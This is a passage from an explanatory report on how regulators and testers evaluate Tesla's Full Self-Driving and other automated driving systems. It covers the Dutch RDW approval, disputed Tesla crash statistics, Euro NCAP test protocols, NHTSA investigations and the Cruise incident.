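Five experts on automated vehicle regulation read the emails for Reuters, and the conciliatory tone of RDW's replies raised concerns among them about its impartiality. RDW's employees often wrote of "shared" or "mutual" objectives. RDW did not comment on the emails. According to Claims Journal, it told Reuters that it assesses all manufacturers' systems objectively and independently, and that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and does not compromise its independence or thoroughness.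 Shortly before the approval, RDW had described the work as a "joint intensive testing programme".

On balance, the emails are good evidence that Tesla influenced how RDW examined the system, but weak evidence that RDW approved an unsafe one. The review continued for about a year after the dispute over the bill, so RDW did not simply give in. It may also have made up for a reduced check in one area with more testing in another. But Article 39 has no fixed test programme for judging whether RDW did too little, so any negotiation over the amount of work is more worrying than it would be for a brake test with a set procedure.

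### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

Tesla supported its application with claims about crashes in the United States. In a November 2024 letter to RDW, Tesla linked to its safety report and claimed that wider use of FSD makes roads safer. Soon after the Dutch approval, Tesla sent Swedish regulators a presentation claiming that cars using FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* explains the problems with these figures.

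For cars using FSD, Tesla counted only crashes that triggered an airbag, but it compared them with a national crash rate that includes much less severe accidents. If, say, one crash in four triggers an airbag, this method would make FSD look four times safer even if it made no difference. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features. The presentation's claim that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives assumes that a Tesla using FSD replaces every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers whom Reuters consulted called the data misleading marketing, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

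The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that the disputed figures were open to question but had played no part in RDW's decision. He refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW also points out that European cars run a different version of the software, so even sound American statistics would be of limited use.

RDW's statements about Tesla's data in general are less consistent. RDW told Sterling that it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla. A day later, NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW had relied partly on Tesla's data and partly on its own tests. RDW's published explanation matches the NL Times report. Most likely, RDW set aside the American statistics and used Tesla's European data after checking it.

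European data can also mislead. Tesla gave regulators a European study, which seven traffic-safety researchers examined for the October investigation. It compared Tesla's professional drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving manually. The FSD cars had covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla used proxies such as hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and indicator use. The researchers considered hard braking a better proxy than honking or indicator use, but said its relation to crash rates is not well established either. None of the seven found evidence in the study that FSD prevents fatal crashes. According to Schröder, Tesla acknowledges in the small print that the results do not support causal conclusions.

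The choice of drivers alone could produce a difference. Suppose the software would brake hard ten times on a certain route. A professional who knows how the software behaves might take over in time to prevent eight of these, and an ordinary owner might prevent three. The recordings would then show two instances of hard braking for the professional and seven for the owner, although the software was identical.

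RDW's comparison may have the same problem, since it also compared test vehicles with the system to other Teslas without it. It may be a different analysis from Tesla's, though, because it covered 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles), while the researchers put the FSD distance in Tesla's study at tens or hundreds of thousands of miles. RDW's experts may have corrected for the difference in drivers, but outsiders can't check this without the analysis.

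RDW has also changed its conclusion. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June "at least as safe". Both times it cited the strict and continuous monitoring of the driver. The June wording is closer to the equivalence that Article 39 requires. Even the April claim compares Tesla's system with other driver assistance systems, so it does not support Tesla's claim that the system is many times safer than a human driving alone.

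### A file that stays closed

RDW has declined to publish its test documents or explain how it evaluated the results, citing a duty to protect information about manufacturers. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*, an earlier article based on the correspondence, describes how Tesla pressed for this secrecy from late 2024 onwards. In April 2025, a Tesla representative asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and wrote that the company could not provide more information until the matter was clarified. RDW replied that manufacturers can always request an exemption from disclosure under the public records law. It told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and does not withhold information at Tesla's request.

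A maker can therefore use confidentiality as a bargaining point even before an approval, when the authority's position is strongest. There is a reasonable case for granting it. Engineers will write more candidly about weaknesses if competitors cannot read what they write, and a description of the network's design or training could be commercially valuable.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for test results. RDW has not explained how its findings on the car's performance would reveal Tesla's technology. Anyone with the car can observe how it reacts to a cyclist, and publishing the reaction would not disclose the code behind it. Oliver Carsten of the University of Leeds, who has helped write European rules on automated driving, told Reuters that he saw no reason why the details of RDW's tests and the system's performance could not be public. RDW could publish totals, failures and pass criteria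 while withholding the scenarios it intends to reuse, which makers might otherwise prepare for.

Six days after the approval, the road safety group ETSC sent RDW a list of questions, according to its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). Around the same time, RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, asked the public to trust the authority because it had tested the system extensively. In June, Karremans said he would consider sharing RDW's research with parliament.

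The public record supports the following account of RDW's access:

| Kind of access | What is known | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | More than 1,000 test runs of RDW's own, on tracks and roads | Scenarios, pass criteria, failures and interventions by the driver |
| Grey-box | Checks of data that Tesla recorded in its test vehicles | Which internal signals the data included, and whether RDW received raw recordings |
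| White-box | No public sign that RDW inspected or ran the network | Whether RDW asked to, and what Tesla answered |
| Documentary | Tesla's statistical analysis and commercially sensitive documents | Hazard analyses, design documents and the full reasons for the exemptions |

There is no sign that RDW had white-box access, and it probably did not inspect the network. RDW has publicly listed its hours, runs and kilometres to answer doubts about its thoroughness, and an inspection would have been a strong further argument. However, RDW could have used its power to see software under the EU's framework law without announcing it.

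The exemptions for end-to-end systems make this gap more important. Where a requirement assumes separate functions, RDW must have accepted some other evidence that Tesla's single network is equally safe. That evidence would help every authority that has to assess a similar system, but it is in the closed part of the file.

### What other countries had before they decided

The other member states did not have to repeat RDW's 18-month review, and most could not have done so quickly. Four days after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager was lobbying Swedish authorities to approve the system, before regulators there had reviewed any documentation. RDW presented its reasons to the EU committee on 5 May, according to Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Estonia was among the countries that wanted to review this material before deciding. It had recognised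 the approval by 16 June, within six weeks of the presentation, as had Belgium, Denmark and Lithuania.

Other authorities received some test information, though the public does not know how much. Norway's road authority reviewed Dutch data on the system and told drivers that Tesla's published statistics made the cars look safer than those data did. Authorities in six countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, refused to release what they had, also citing trade secrets. Greece appears to have used weaker evidence. When it announced that it intended to approve the system, a regulator there cited data from across the Atlantic that showed a large drop in accidents. The transport ministry would not say whether the data came from Tesla.

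Some regulators also had direct experience of the car. A Danish official wrote that the test vehicles performed very well in Copenhagen's rush hour. Rides like this can reveal obvious faults, but they are a small sample, and the maker may choose the car, the driver and the route.

Finland's transport agency, Traficom, made a more detailed assessment. It reviewed the approval documents with both RDW and Tesla, and did not dispute the system's potential safety benefits. But it questioned whether drivers with their hands off the wheel would have enough time to react on a slippery road, since they must first reach for the wheel, perhaps while the software is turning it. It also asked about overtaking on roads where bends and hills block the view.

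Speeding was another concern, because drivers can set the system to exceed the detected limit by up to 50 per cent, which would allow 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. The system adapts to the situation and does not hold that speed constantly. Tesla argued that drivers need the margin when the system misreads a limit, and a Belgian road test later found that this happens often. Mannes and Roy report in *Sweden may oppose Tesla's supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* that Sweden's transport administration nevertheless recommended voting against EU approval unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed limits.

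None of these objections required access to the network. Any user can see the speed setting, and Tesla's manual warns of sudden mistakes and of weaker performance on roads with sharp bends. Authorities with less access than RDW could therefore raise serious questions, but they were less able to answer them, because estimating how often the system makes a dangerous mistake on a winding road requires test data that Tesla and RDW hold.

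### Where the EU vote stands

As of 5 December 2026, the member states have not voted. The committee discussed the application at two earlier meetings, and nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands with national approvals (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). The draft agenda for 15 December is the first to mention a possible vote. Approval needs 55 per cent of the member states, or at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

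Large countries' votes matter most because of the population rule. *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, rejected the system in July over speeding and driver monitoring, but announced on 4 December that France would vote in favour. A yes vote would give Tesla the right to offer the system in France, though the company would choose when to activate it and in which cars. The Commission would also have to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Any maker could then use the adapted rules.

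Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed Tesla must make safety-related changes before the system can receive EU-wide approval. RDW's 1,000 test runs took place before the April approval, so they cannot show how a later version drives. A few extra tests may be enough if the changes affect only a menu setting, but if Tesla has to retrain the network, RDW will need to decide how much of its testing to repeat. Under current practice, the public would not see the reasons for that decision either.

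## What can Euro NCAP and other outsiders learn from the car alone?

Euro NCAP publishes star ratings but cannot keep a car off the road. Carmakers cooperate because the ratings influence buyers. New rules took effect in January 2026, and Euro NCAP (2025) called them its largest revision since it introduced the overall rating in 2009. The rating now has four parts: safe driving, crash avoidance, protection during a crash and rescue afterwards.

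Driving software matters most for crash avoidance, where laboratories test whether the car warns, brakes or steers in an emergency while a human is driving. A high score is therefore evidence about these emergency functions, but a buyer can learn little from it about how a driver assistance system handles a roundabout.

### How Euro NCAP gets its cars

Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) lets a carmaker, a Euro NCAP member organisation or a third party nominate a model that is on sale in Europe or about to be, and requires whoever nominates it to pay for the tests. A maker cannot avoid a rating by declining to pay, because a member can pay instead. Whoever pays normally chooses the laboratory, but a make's cars may not be tested at the same one more than three times in a row.

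The test car must be a type-approved production car that has the latest software and can legally be sold without modification. Euro NCAP wants it selected at random, ideally from a dealer, a distribution centre or the production line, but concedes that this often conflicts with makers' wish to have a rating when the model goes on sale. If inspectors find prototype parts in a car, Euro NCAP requires a new test at the maker's expense. For the maker's next two models, it then selects cars by stricter methods, such as taking them from dealers' stock, and waits at least a month after the first deliveries.

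Before each test, the laboratory compares the software version on the car's screen with the version the maker has declared to be the latest. Euro NCAP publishes the version number, so owners can check whether their car still runs the tested version. But a laboratory that cannot see the code has to trust that two cars with the same number run the same software.

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) allows the maker's staff to attend the preparation and check the set-up. They can ask the laboratory to change something, but they may not themselves change anything that influences the result, such as the position of a dummy. Anyone who interferes gets a warning the first time and has to leave the site the second time. At the maker's request, the laboratory drives the car for up to 100 kilometres in ordinary traffic so that the sensors can calibrate themselves. It also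 does up to ten slow runs to confirm that the system works at all.

### A stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h

Testing every variation of every scenario would take too long, so Euro NCAP asks the maker to predict the results and then checks a sample. It divides each scenario into a grid of cases. Before testing begins, the maker submits a predicted colour for each case, from green (best) to red (worst). The maker can base a prediction on simulation or claim a result without evidence.

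In one of the simplest scenarios, the tested car approaches a stationary motorcycle from behind. The grid combines eight speeds, from 10 to 80 km/h, with five points of impact across the front of the car, which gives 40 cases. Euro NCAP uses the following colours at 60 km/h:

| Colour | Speed at impact | Results accepted as matching the prediction | Points for a standard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No impact | Below 2 km/h | 1 |
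| Yellow | Up to 10 km/h | Up to 12 km/h | 0.75 |
| Orange | Over 10, up to 20 km/h | Over 8, up to 22 km/h | 0.5 |
| Brown | Over 20, up to 30 km/h | Over 18, up to 32 km/h | 0.25 |
| Red | Over 30 km/h | Not tested | 0 |

At this speed the protocol normally tests the collision warning. When the alarm sounds, a robot waits 1.2 seconds, to imitate a driver's reaction, and then brakes, slowing the car by about 4 metres per second every second. The car covers 20 metres while the robot waits and needs another 35 metres to stop, so the alarm must sound about 55 metres from the motorcycle, or 3.3 seconds before impact. If it sounds 3.1 seconds before impact, the car hits the motorcycle at about 18 km/h, which is orange. At 2.8 seconds the impact speed is about 29 km/h, which is brown. An alarm that sounds half a second late therefore loses the car three-quarters of the points. These figures assume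 the car doesn't also brake by itself. The maker can have the laboratory test automatic braking instead.

Suppose the maker predicts yellow for an impact at the centre of the car. If the car hits the motorcycle at 11 km/h, the prediction stands, because Euro NCAP allows 2 km/h for differences between laboratories. At 13 km/h the prediction is wrong and the true colour is orange. The laboratory may then make two more runs at the maker's expense, and both must match the prediction for the car to pass that test.

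Euro NCAP picks the cases at random, excluding any for which the maker predicted red. For the motorcycle, it picks three from the standard range and two from the extended range, which has somewhat harder variations. The standard range is worth 1.2 points. If the predicted colours average 0.9 points per case, the maker starts with 1.08 points. It keeps all of them if all three standard tests match the predictions, and about 0.72 if two do. If only one matches, the maker keeps 0.36 points if it simulated its predictions and none if it claimed them without simulation.

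Random selection makes exaggerating risky, even with only three tests per scenario. If a maker has exaggerated one in five of its predictions for a scenario, three random tests will miss all of them about half the time. But if it exaggerates that much in ten scenarios, the chance that the tests miss all of it falls to about one in 800. The protocol's tables add up to 129 track tests for frontal collisions if the maker claims some performance everywhere. A car that does better than predicted also passes, so a maker that is unsure about a case can safely predict a slightly worse colour.

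Some cases are too dangerous for the track, including all head-on collisions and tests in which the car follows a motorcycle that brakes from more than 80 km/h. For these, Euro NCAP picks cases at random and the maker supplies evidence from simulation or its own track tests. Euro NCAP reserves the right to test them physically, but it normally has to judge head-on collisions without seeing the car avoid one.

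A car could also do well in such tests by braking too readily. If a system takes more than 35 km/h off the car's speed, Euro NCAP requires a dossier showing that it rarely brakes without reason in real traffic. The laboratory may check this with scenarios in which the car should not brake, but a few runs on an empty track cannot show how often a car brakes without reason over thousands of kilometres. Euro NCAP therefore relies mainly on the maker's data here too.

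Euro NCAP therefore has more than the car to work from. Its laboratories have black-box access, and the maker's dossiers add some documentary access. Euro NCAP has no legal right to the dossiers or the predictions, but a maker that withholds required information gets no score for that part of the assessment if a member is paying for the tests. If the maker is paying, the tests cannot start. If a maker submits no predictions at all, Euro NCAP's secretariat chooses the tests.

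In return, Euro NCAP promises to keep the maker's data confidential. But it publishes its scenarios and pass criteria, whereas RDW has kept its own secret in the Tesla case. Anyone can therefore check what a Euro NCAP rating means, though makers can also tune their cars to the tests.

### What the simulations assume

Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), the maker produces all the virtual test data by running its own model of the car on its own computers, and uploads the results to a Euro NCAP server. Euro NCAP provides optional scenario files but does not receive a copy of the driving software.

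The maker first compares its simulator with its own track tests, then uses it to predict the colours. After Euro NCAP has picked the cases to verify, the maker uploads its simulated run of each case and the laboratory drives the same case on the track. The server compares the two. In scenarios like the one with the motorcycle, the start of braking may differ by up to 0.2 seconds and the impact speed by up to 1 metre per second (3.6 km/h). Euro NCAP marked these limits as provisional. At least 75 per cent of the verification tests in a group of scenarios must meet the criteria. If they do not, the maker may simulate again. If the new results also fail, Euro NCAP scores the predictions as it would claims without evidence.

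The simulator may assume "perfect perception", meaning that every object within a sensor's idealised field of view is treated as certain to exist and is recognised as the physical sensors would classify it. A real camera may need time to recognise a motorcycle against a dark background, and a car at 60 km/h travels more than 8 metres in half a second. The comparison would expose a half-second delay in a standard case that the laboratory picks, because the limit is 0.2 seconds, but the delay could go unnoticed in cases that nobody drives.

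The check is weaker in the extended range, where Euro NCAP shifts the braking curves so that braking starts at the same moment and then compares only their shape. A simulation that brakes at the wrong time can therefore qualify, although the car must still achieve the predicted colour on the track.

This is a reasonable way to check whether the car would brake hard enough after recognising an obstacle, but it is poor evidence that the car will recognise the obstacle in time. Better evidence of that has to come from track tests or driving on real roads.

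### Robustness layers

A motorcycle is unusually easy to see on a standard Euro NCAP track. The surface is dry and nearly level, visibility exceeds a kilometre, and the laboratory avoids driving towards the sun and keeps other vehicles, bridges and shiny surfaces out of view. Results are therefore comparable between laboratories, but they do not show whether a car would do as well on an ordinary street.

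Since January, Euro NCAP has therefore added small changes, called robustness layers, to its standard scenarios. Some change how the other road user moves, including its speed, braking, starting position or direction. In another, a human rather than a robot drives the test car. The rest change what the sensors detect, for example through different clothing, rain, darkness, glare or objects beside the road.

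Laboratories use the track to test the changes in movement. In the motorcycle scenario, they can turn the motorcycle by 10 degrees one way or 20 degrees the other, or let a human drive. The human driver then takes over the accelerator from the robot eight seconds before the expected impact and the steering wheel four seconds before. The driver has to steer steadily without reacting to the motorcycle, and Euro NCAP suggests looking at a phone to make this easier.

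For each scenario, Euro NCAP randomly picks one layer for which the maker has predicted good performance, and the laboratory applies it to all the standard verification tests. If the car does worse than predicted, the layer counts as failed, and the laboratory repeats the test without it. A layer that fails in two motorcycle scenarios counts as failed in all motorcycle scenarios.

Euro NCAP relies mostly on the maker's own data from real traffic for changes in what the sensors detect. The function must stay available under these changes but may perform somewhat worse. Euro NCAP can order a track test for some of these layers, such as darkness or roadside clutter, but does not do so routinely. Eight layers apply to the stationary motorcycle and share 0.15 points equally. Six of them concern perception, so the maker can earn three-quarters of those points with its own data.

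The effect on the rating is small for now. About 80 per cent of the score for frontal collisions comes from the standard range and 10 per cent each from the extended range and the robustness layers. A car can earn robustness points in a scenario only if it gets at least half of the standard points for that scenario.

### What small changes did to four cars

*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes the three years of research behind the layers, which drew on crash data, academic studies and pilot tests at several tracks. Euro NCAP also enlarged the grids. For the scenario where the car ahead brakes, the earlier protocol had four test cases, while the new one combines eleven speeds with seven points of impact.

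In the early research, testers put four unnamed cars through two simple scenarios, an adult running into the road from the far side and a stationary car ahead, and then varied them. In the pedestrian scenario, they added a speed bump, a parked car, traffic cones or a cyclist who partly hid the pedestrian. They also dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, stopped its legs from moving, or placed a second pedestrian next to it. In other runs, the test car weaved by 20 or 40 centimetres. They turned the stationary car by 45, 135 or 180 degrees. For each variation, they recorded the share of runs in which the test car performed worse.

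Cars that did well in the standard scenario generally still did well when the speed or point of impact changed moderately. They did worse when they had less time to react, for instance when a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstacle and would have been struck by the near side of the car's front. Palao and colleagues attribute this to late detection and braking, since the systems remained available.

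The robustness layers revealed further weaknesses. Changes in movement had a large effect more often than changes in what the sensors detected. But some systems that had scored highly in the standard scenario performed much worse after a seemingly trivial visual change, such as a parked car, a few traffic cones or a partly hidden pedestrian.

Four cars are too few to estimate how many models have such weaknesses, and the paper grades the results in broad bands. Palao and colleagues think it is too early to conclude firmly whether perception or control matters more. But the results show that a car that brakes well for a pedestrian on an empty track may not do so when there are cones beside the road. A laboratory could find this out without knowing anything about the software, by changing one test condition at a time.

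There is less evidence for other kinds of crash. Systems that keep a car in its lane were generally stable under moderate changes, but Euro NCAP could not systematically measure the effect of worn markings or darkness. For low-speed collisions, it tested only one car, with a few variations. The car did well, but the researchers did not consider it representative. Euro NCAP has postponed those layers until 2029.

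### Speed limits in Brussels

A test track also cannot reproduce the road signs of a whole country. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) reports that Euro NCAP's independent checks of speed-limit information will include driving on public roads for the first time. This change is relevant to Tesla's driver assistance system because several governments objected to its speeding before the EU vote.

In July 2026, the Belgian non-profit johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's system on about 400 kilometres of road over three days. It concentrated on streets where speed matters most to people outside the car: 30 km/h zones, residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, and cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists.

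In the Brussels region, the car exceeded the limit in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h road segments tested and averaged 44 km/h in those segments, according to johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). Citing the World Health Organization, the group says a pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h. The car also broke the 20 km/h limit in 42 per cent of cases in residential zones and repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets.

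In the great majority of the 30 km/h zones, the car also showed the driver the wrong limit. It often recognised the 30 sign and then displayed 50. This weakens the argument that the supervising driver will correct the system's mistakes, since a driver who misses the sign and trusts the screen has no reason to brake. But the group found that the car generally drove cautiously and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists, and often let them go first.

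Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions, but had released a study earlier in September saying that cars using the system do not speed excessively and keep pace with surrounding traffic. This could be generally true and still fit the Belgian results, because a car that keeps pace with speeding traffic is also speeding. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system in Belgium, called it "a learning system" that adapts over time and said that the driver remains fully responsible. RDW said it would consider the report in its monitoring, but that conclusions require a thorough evaluation of all relevant information.

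The campaign group's three-day driving test is good evidence that the fault exists and is common in Brussels. The group published videos, and anyone with the same car can drive the same streets. But three days of driving cannot give a reliable error rate for Belgium or Europe. The group chose the kinds of street where it expected problems to matter, and another software version or speed setting might give different results. Judging whether the system makes these streets more dangerous would also require knowing how fast people drive there without it.

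A longer test can show whether a mistake recurs. University of Queensland (2026) published an account of 100 days with Tesla's system in Australia. The car often drove more smoothly and precisely than a human could, but it weaved from side to side almost every time it approached a certain small bridge. It also had trouble with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those near schools. An inspector on a short visit might never have driven to the bridge, or might have crossed it once and attributed the weaving to chance.

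### Faults without causes

Testers who have only the car can find failures, repeat them and compare cars under the same conditions. They don't need the maker's permission, and they can publish the results. They have much more trouble explaining why a car failed.

The Belgian group got closer to an explanation than most, because Tesla's screen displays some of what the software has detected. The car showed the 30 sign and then a limit of 50, so it had evidently detected the sign. Its average speed of 44 km/h was below the limit on the screen, so it may have been following the wrong limit. Perhaps the software gave an outdated map priority over the sign, or treated the limit as ending at the next junction when it applied to the whole zone. Or the displayed limit may have little influence on the car's speed, and the network may have learned to drive as fast as the traffic around it. Correcting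 the map would solve only the first of these three possible problems.

An outsider could narrow down the possible causes. If the display always changed at the first junction after the sign, the map would be a less likely cause. If the car drove at the same speed whichever limit it displayed, the display would probably not be controlling its speed. But each comparison takes many drives on suitable streets, and a software update may change the behaviour before the tester has finished. The Australian bridge is even harder to investigate. The account suggests that the car can misread road markings and layouts that humans find easy to read, but a driver cannot change the markings on the bridge to test this.

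Palao and colleagues argue that consumer testers gain little from knowing whether a failure began in perception, control or another part of the software. Euro NCAP therefore judges only observable behaviour. Palao and colleagues also expect failures to become harder to trace to a single module as AI takes over more of the driving decisions. Their argument makes sense for a buyer, who cannot repair the car and only needs to know whether it will stop, but it is less convincing for an authority that has to decide whether a repair will also work on other roads.

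If a car does unexpectedly badly in a Euro NCAP test, the maker can request a retest, provided the original test took place no later than four months after the first deliveries. Euro NCAP then requires the maker to identify the root cause, show that its solution is robust, change the production cars and update those already sold. The laboratory can confirm that the modified car passes the test, but it has no access to the software, so it depends on the maker to explain what went wrong.

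## How does access differ in the United States, Britain and China?

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can order a carmaker to explain why a car failed, which Euro NCAP cannot do. But NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, so it usually starts asking questions after something has gone wrong. China requires permission first, and Britain will too once its new law is fully in force.

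### Self-certification and the Cybercab

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which by law must be specific and objective. According to Sidley, none of these standards covered how an ADS drives as of March 2026. NHTSA can buy a car and test it against the standards, but no federal test covers how an ADS responds when another vehicle cuts in front of it.

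Tesla's Cybercab shows how late the US regulator, NHTSA, may step in. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that the car met all applicable standards, and on 3 September 2026 it began commercial service with a few of them in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), dated the same day, opened an audit of the process and data behind that claim. Among other things, the audit asks how far the claim depends on Tesla's own judgement that some standards do not apply to such a car. NHTSA gave Tesla until 30 September to answer, according to dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026). By contrast, the Dutch authority spent 18 months reviewing a Tesla system with a supervising driver before any customer could use it.

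Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was working on federal rules for driving behaviour. The regulatory agenda published by the White House budget office (OMB) lists a plan to seek comment on how to assess an ADS. NHTSA expects the eventual tests to be "objective, practicable, and repeatable", which would suit self-certification because a manufacturer could run them itself.

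### The crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes in which an ADS or a driver assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The rule covers those 30 seconds because a system may hand control back to the driver just before impact. The current version of the rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025.

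A company has five days to report a crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed away. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000 or the automated vehicle hit something. The five days run from the day the company learns of the crash, even if only from an unverified news story or customer complaint.

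Companies don't have to tell NHTSA about near misses, such as when an automated car reacts late to a cut-in and the other driver swerves clear. In *Agency Information Collection Activities*, a May 2026 notice, NHTSA kept its reporting order unchanged and argued that near-miss reports would add to the burden on industry. It estimates the present burden at 19,208 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time jobs across all the companies. That is small, but near misses are far more common than crashes, and someone would have to define them. The order lasts until 2028, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent rule.

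The public sees less than NHTSA does. A company may ask the agency to keep confidential the three items an outside researcher would most want: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions limit what the public can learn from the federal records.

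The order also depends on companies knowing about their own crashes and reporting them on time. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) because many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crash. A late report is not necessarily a violation, since Tesla may have learned of the crash late, but NHTSA cannot identify and act on a pattern of crashes until it has the reports.

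### What NHTSA can demand

NHTSA has broad powers after a vehicle is sold. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, its officers can copy records, enter factories, inspect a crashed vehicle and impound it for up to 72 hours. The agency can also summon witnesses and require answers under oath. If a company defies an order, the government can go to court.

The agency has used these powers in its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which began in October 2024 after four reported crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust. It is examining whether the software detects when its cameras can no longer see properly and warns the driver in time. By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either gave no warning or gave one only immediately before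 impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. It also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, so NHTSA suspects that there were more.

The agency then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which now covers 3.2 million cars. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

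NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. For each crash, NHTSA asks for the video, the logs from the car's internal network and a rendering of the software's planned path. It asks how long the system takes to recognise fog and then to alert the driver. It also requests internal emails about a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. Finally, it asks Tesla to describe the software logic that detects poor visibility, give the size of the training datasets and supply ten random training examples of each condition that triggers a warning.

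Tesla's software for detecting poor visibility triggers a warning when its confidence value is above a cut-off. NHTSA has asked for the cut-offs, the counts of correct and false detections, and the reasons for any change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cut-off catches 900 of 1,000 foggy scenes but gives 50 false alarms in clear weather, while a higher one gives only five false alarms but catches 700 foggy scenes. A track tester with only the car would see that a warning came late or not at all, but NHTSA could use the records to find out whether Tesla accepted more missed fog in exchange for fewer false alarms.

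This is documentary and grey-box access, and it is more specific about a learned system than anything in the UN regulations. It falls short of white-box access because NHTSA asked Tesla to describe the logic, but did not ask for the network's weights or a working copy to run. The letter's definition of a document includes program libraries, so a later request for code would need little new legal justification.

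Some questions can be answered without such powers. For example, anyone with a Tesla and a closed track could test whether the cabin camera still works when the driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens. Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government that question after NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted at the wheel, according to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*.

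NHTSA's investigations are slow, and the cars stay on the road while they continue. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it until 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those for the crash files and internal emails. That was almost two years after the investigation began. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into violations of red lights and other traffic laws. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) followed in December, with answers due on 19 January. NHTSA (2026) moved part of that deadline to 23 February, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) granted more time in March.

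A company that does not answer fully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The fine for one ignored request would take more than 13 years to reach the maximum. If NHTSA counted all 24 requests as separate violations, the fines would reach it in about seven months. Neither outcome is a strong threat to a company of Tesla's size, though a court order or a recall would be.

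### California's permits and the Cruise case

California does require permission before a company tests or deploys an ADS. Under the rules that applied in 2023, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission had to license any passenger service. An applicant described its operational design domain, summarised its testing and certified that the vehicle was safe to deploy. The DMV received mostly documents, but it could suspend a permit immediately if it saw an unreasonable risk to the public or found that a company had misrepresented safety information.

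It did both to Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

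The next morning, Cruise staff met officials from the city, NHTSA and the DMV. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's public statement said that the human driver had caused the first impact and that Cruise's car had braked, but it did not mention the dragging.

According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed at their meeting ended when the car first stopped. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging.

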